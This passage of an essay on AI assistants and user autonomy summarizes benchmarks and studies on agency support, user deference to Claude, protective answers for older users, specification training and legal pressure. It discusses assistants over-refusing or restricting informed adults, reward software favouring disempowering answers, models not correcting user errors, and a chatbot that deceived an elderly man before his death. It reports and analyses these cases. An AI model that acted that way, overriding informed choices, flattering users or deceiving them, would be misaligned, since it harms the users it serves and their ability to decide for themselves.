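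Yet Anthropic's models did best at leaving important decisions to the user, scoring 59.5 percent, compared with 26.1 percent for OpenAI's and 17.8 percent for xAI's. The two results are compatible, because an adviser can insist that a decision is yours while pressing you to make the usual choice. An assistant might do this to Leila by telling her the choice was hers but repeatedly bringing up the valley walk. However, a passion for palindromes is a strange test case. Even a respectful friend might ask whether someone really meant to give up a better salary for palindromes, and people's reasons for walking alone are much easier to understand.

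Models from every developer except xAI typically neither repeated a factual error in a user's message nor pointed it out. Failing to correct the error would be dangerous for a hiker who had the wrong sunset time. Models had improved more at asking clarifying questions. Twelve older models scored under 10 percent on this, while GPT-5, its "Thinking" version, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62 and 81 percent.

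Sturgeon and colleagues sometimes count resisting a user's request as support for her agency. In their tests of important decisions, users asked the model to decide for them and gave reasons, such as stress. The typical answer was hesitant but ended with a recommendation, which lost the model points. But if Leila asks whether she should go, "I wouldn't, because you haven't practised stopping a fall" is a useful reply. She can still ignore it, and she may reasonably want to defer to better judgment, as Scanlon does in an exotic restaurant.

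People also disagree about what supports agency. The researchers asked 468 people to rate a sample of answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual raters agreed with the average of the other raters at only 0.32, while o3's scores agreed with the average human rating at 0.58. The tests were all in English, and each used a single message, so they could not measure whether a model keeps repeating a warning. The results are also becoming dated, as OpenAI retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026.

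### People who ask for permission

Some users hand their decisions to an assistant without any pressure from it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product. The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to look for conversations that might leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or take over actions that ought to express their own values.

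Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, users treated the assistant as a master or guru and asked its permission for basic decisions, with phrases such as "can I" and "you know better than me". They asked about daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety, over six to more than a hundred exchanges.

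This is not paternalism, because the users invited the assistant to take charge. But if Leila asks "May I go?", an assistant that answers "yes" or "no" accepts an authority over her that it does not have. It would do better to tell her that she doesn't need permission, give its opinion of the plan, and ask what she hopes to get from the trip and how much danger she is willing to accept.

Sharma and colleagues are concerned about deference that leads people away from their own values. Some users, for example, sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers do not treat all deference as harmful. A climber who follows her guide's instructions is still pursuing her own aim. They could seldom see what people did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

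Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. The rise may partly reflect changes in who gave feedback, and the study does not attribute it to any particular version of Claude.

### Older users

An older Leila might get a more protective answer to the same request. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in *GRANDGUARD* on 500 requests they considered risky for older people, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. An answer counted as safe only if it acknowledged the age-related danger and either refused or offered a safer alternative instead of giving harmful instructions.

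Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe answers to 89.8 percent of the requests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 87.4 percent and GPT-5.1 to 56.2 percent. The other seven models scored from 45.0 down to 22.6 percent: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 judged the answers first, and the researchers settled the cases in which the two models disagreed.

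These scores measure protectiveness as well as safety. Suppose Leila is 74 and has climbed in winter for 40 years. An assistant that warned her about ice and then gave her the route could fail the second requirement. An assistant that suggested a safer route without mentioning her age would fail the first, though she might prefer that answer. GPT-5.1 failed exactly one requirement in 30.2 percent of its answers and both in 13.6 percent. Some of the answers that failed only one may have been good answers to a competent adult.

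Fan and colleagues also found that models often identified a risk but did not act on it, which they call a gap between knowledge and action. Gemini 2.5 Flash classed 95.2 percent of the requests as unsafe when asked to judge them, but gave safe answers to only 45.0 percent. This was probably a failure in many cases, especially where the user seemed suicidal or confused. But a good adviser also helps with things they know are dangerous when the person understands the danger.

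The worry behind the benchmark is serious. In 2025 a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment died after a chatbot posing as his partner persuaded him to travel alone. He had been deceived, so soft paternalism would have supported stopping the chatbot and warning him. His case does not show that other 76-year-olds need protection when they make their own travel plans. Fan and colleagues accept that safeguards can reduce autonomy by making assistants refuse too often, and they recommend treating age as one cue among several.

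Their own safeguard analyses each request and adds hidden safety instructions before passing it to the model. It raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 39.6 to 91.8 percent. The user can read the resulting warning but not the instructions behind it. Caregivers can also write their own rules for a version of the safeguard. If Leila's daughter had written a rule against solo trips, an assistant following it should tell Leila that the rule exists and whom to ask about changing it. Otherwise, it would be steering her without her knowledge.

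The researchers checked for false alarms by testing versions of the requests with the risk removed. This can show whether a filter blocks harmless questions, but not whether it lets an older person take a risk she has chosen. A better test would give models the same request for help with a hike from a 38-year-old and a 74-year-old with equal fitness and experience, and compare the answers.

### Training a model on both safety and helpfulness

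Companies can change how far a model protects people by changing the written principles they train it on. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.6-27B on a specification with chapters on being safe, ethical and genuinely helpful. The model invented moral dilemmas, wrote marking schemes for them and graded its own answers. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether somebody had given permission, so that the right response also differed.

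Training on the full specification reduced the model's harm score on AgentHarm, a test of harmful requests to AI agents, from 22.6 to 14.8. Its score on harmless versions of the same tasks barely changed, from 76.6 to 76.7. Leaving out the chapter on helpfulness made the model safer still but lowered its score on the harmless tasks to 66.8. A specification that covered only helpfulness did little to reduce harmful behaviour on AgentHarm. Training can therefore make a model safer without making it much less useful, provided that the specification covers both safety and helpfulness.

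The model also did not refuse noticeably more often after training. Its rate of excessive refusals on XSTest was 1.2 percent before training and 0.8 or 1.6 percent afterwards, depending on the training method. But none of these tests covered risks that an informed adult takes with her own safety. The paired dilemmas could be adapted to test this. In one version Leila would know about the ice, and in the other she would think the path was clear. The model would have to explain the danger only to the second Leila before helping her.

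### Lawsuits and user ratings

Companies have legal reasons to make assistants more protective. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI published its rules for teenagers under growing pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits alleged that using ChatGPT had contributed to suicide and psychosis, and that OpenAI had failed to provide adequate safeguards and had influenced vulnerable users to make harmful decisions.

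These claims concern vulnerable people, whose choices in a crisis may not be fully their own, so protecting them more strongly does not require hard paternalism. But a company that fears lawsuits may restrict far more than this, because broad caution is simpler than working out which users understand what they are doing. Leila's family might sue if she dies on the ridge, but nobody will sue if an assistant talks a million people out of trips they would have enjoyed. The nurse who forbade a harmless walk faced the same imbalance.

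User ratings can push companies the other way. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The researchers also tested software that scores answers during training. It sometimes gave higher scores to answers with this potential, although its makers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. A company that followed these ratings could end up with an assistant that praises Leila's plan instead of pointing out the ice.

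Lawsuits and ratings may not balance each other, since an assistant could be too agreeable about a delusion and too cautious about a hike. Companies could check for both faults by reporting how often their assistants refuse informed adults and how often they endanger vulnerable people. Courts could treat a clear and specific warning as evidence of reasonable care, much as HSE supports care providers who have assessed a risk properly. The company would then face less legal risk if its assistant warned Leila before helping her.
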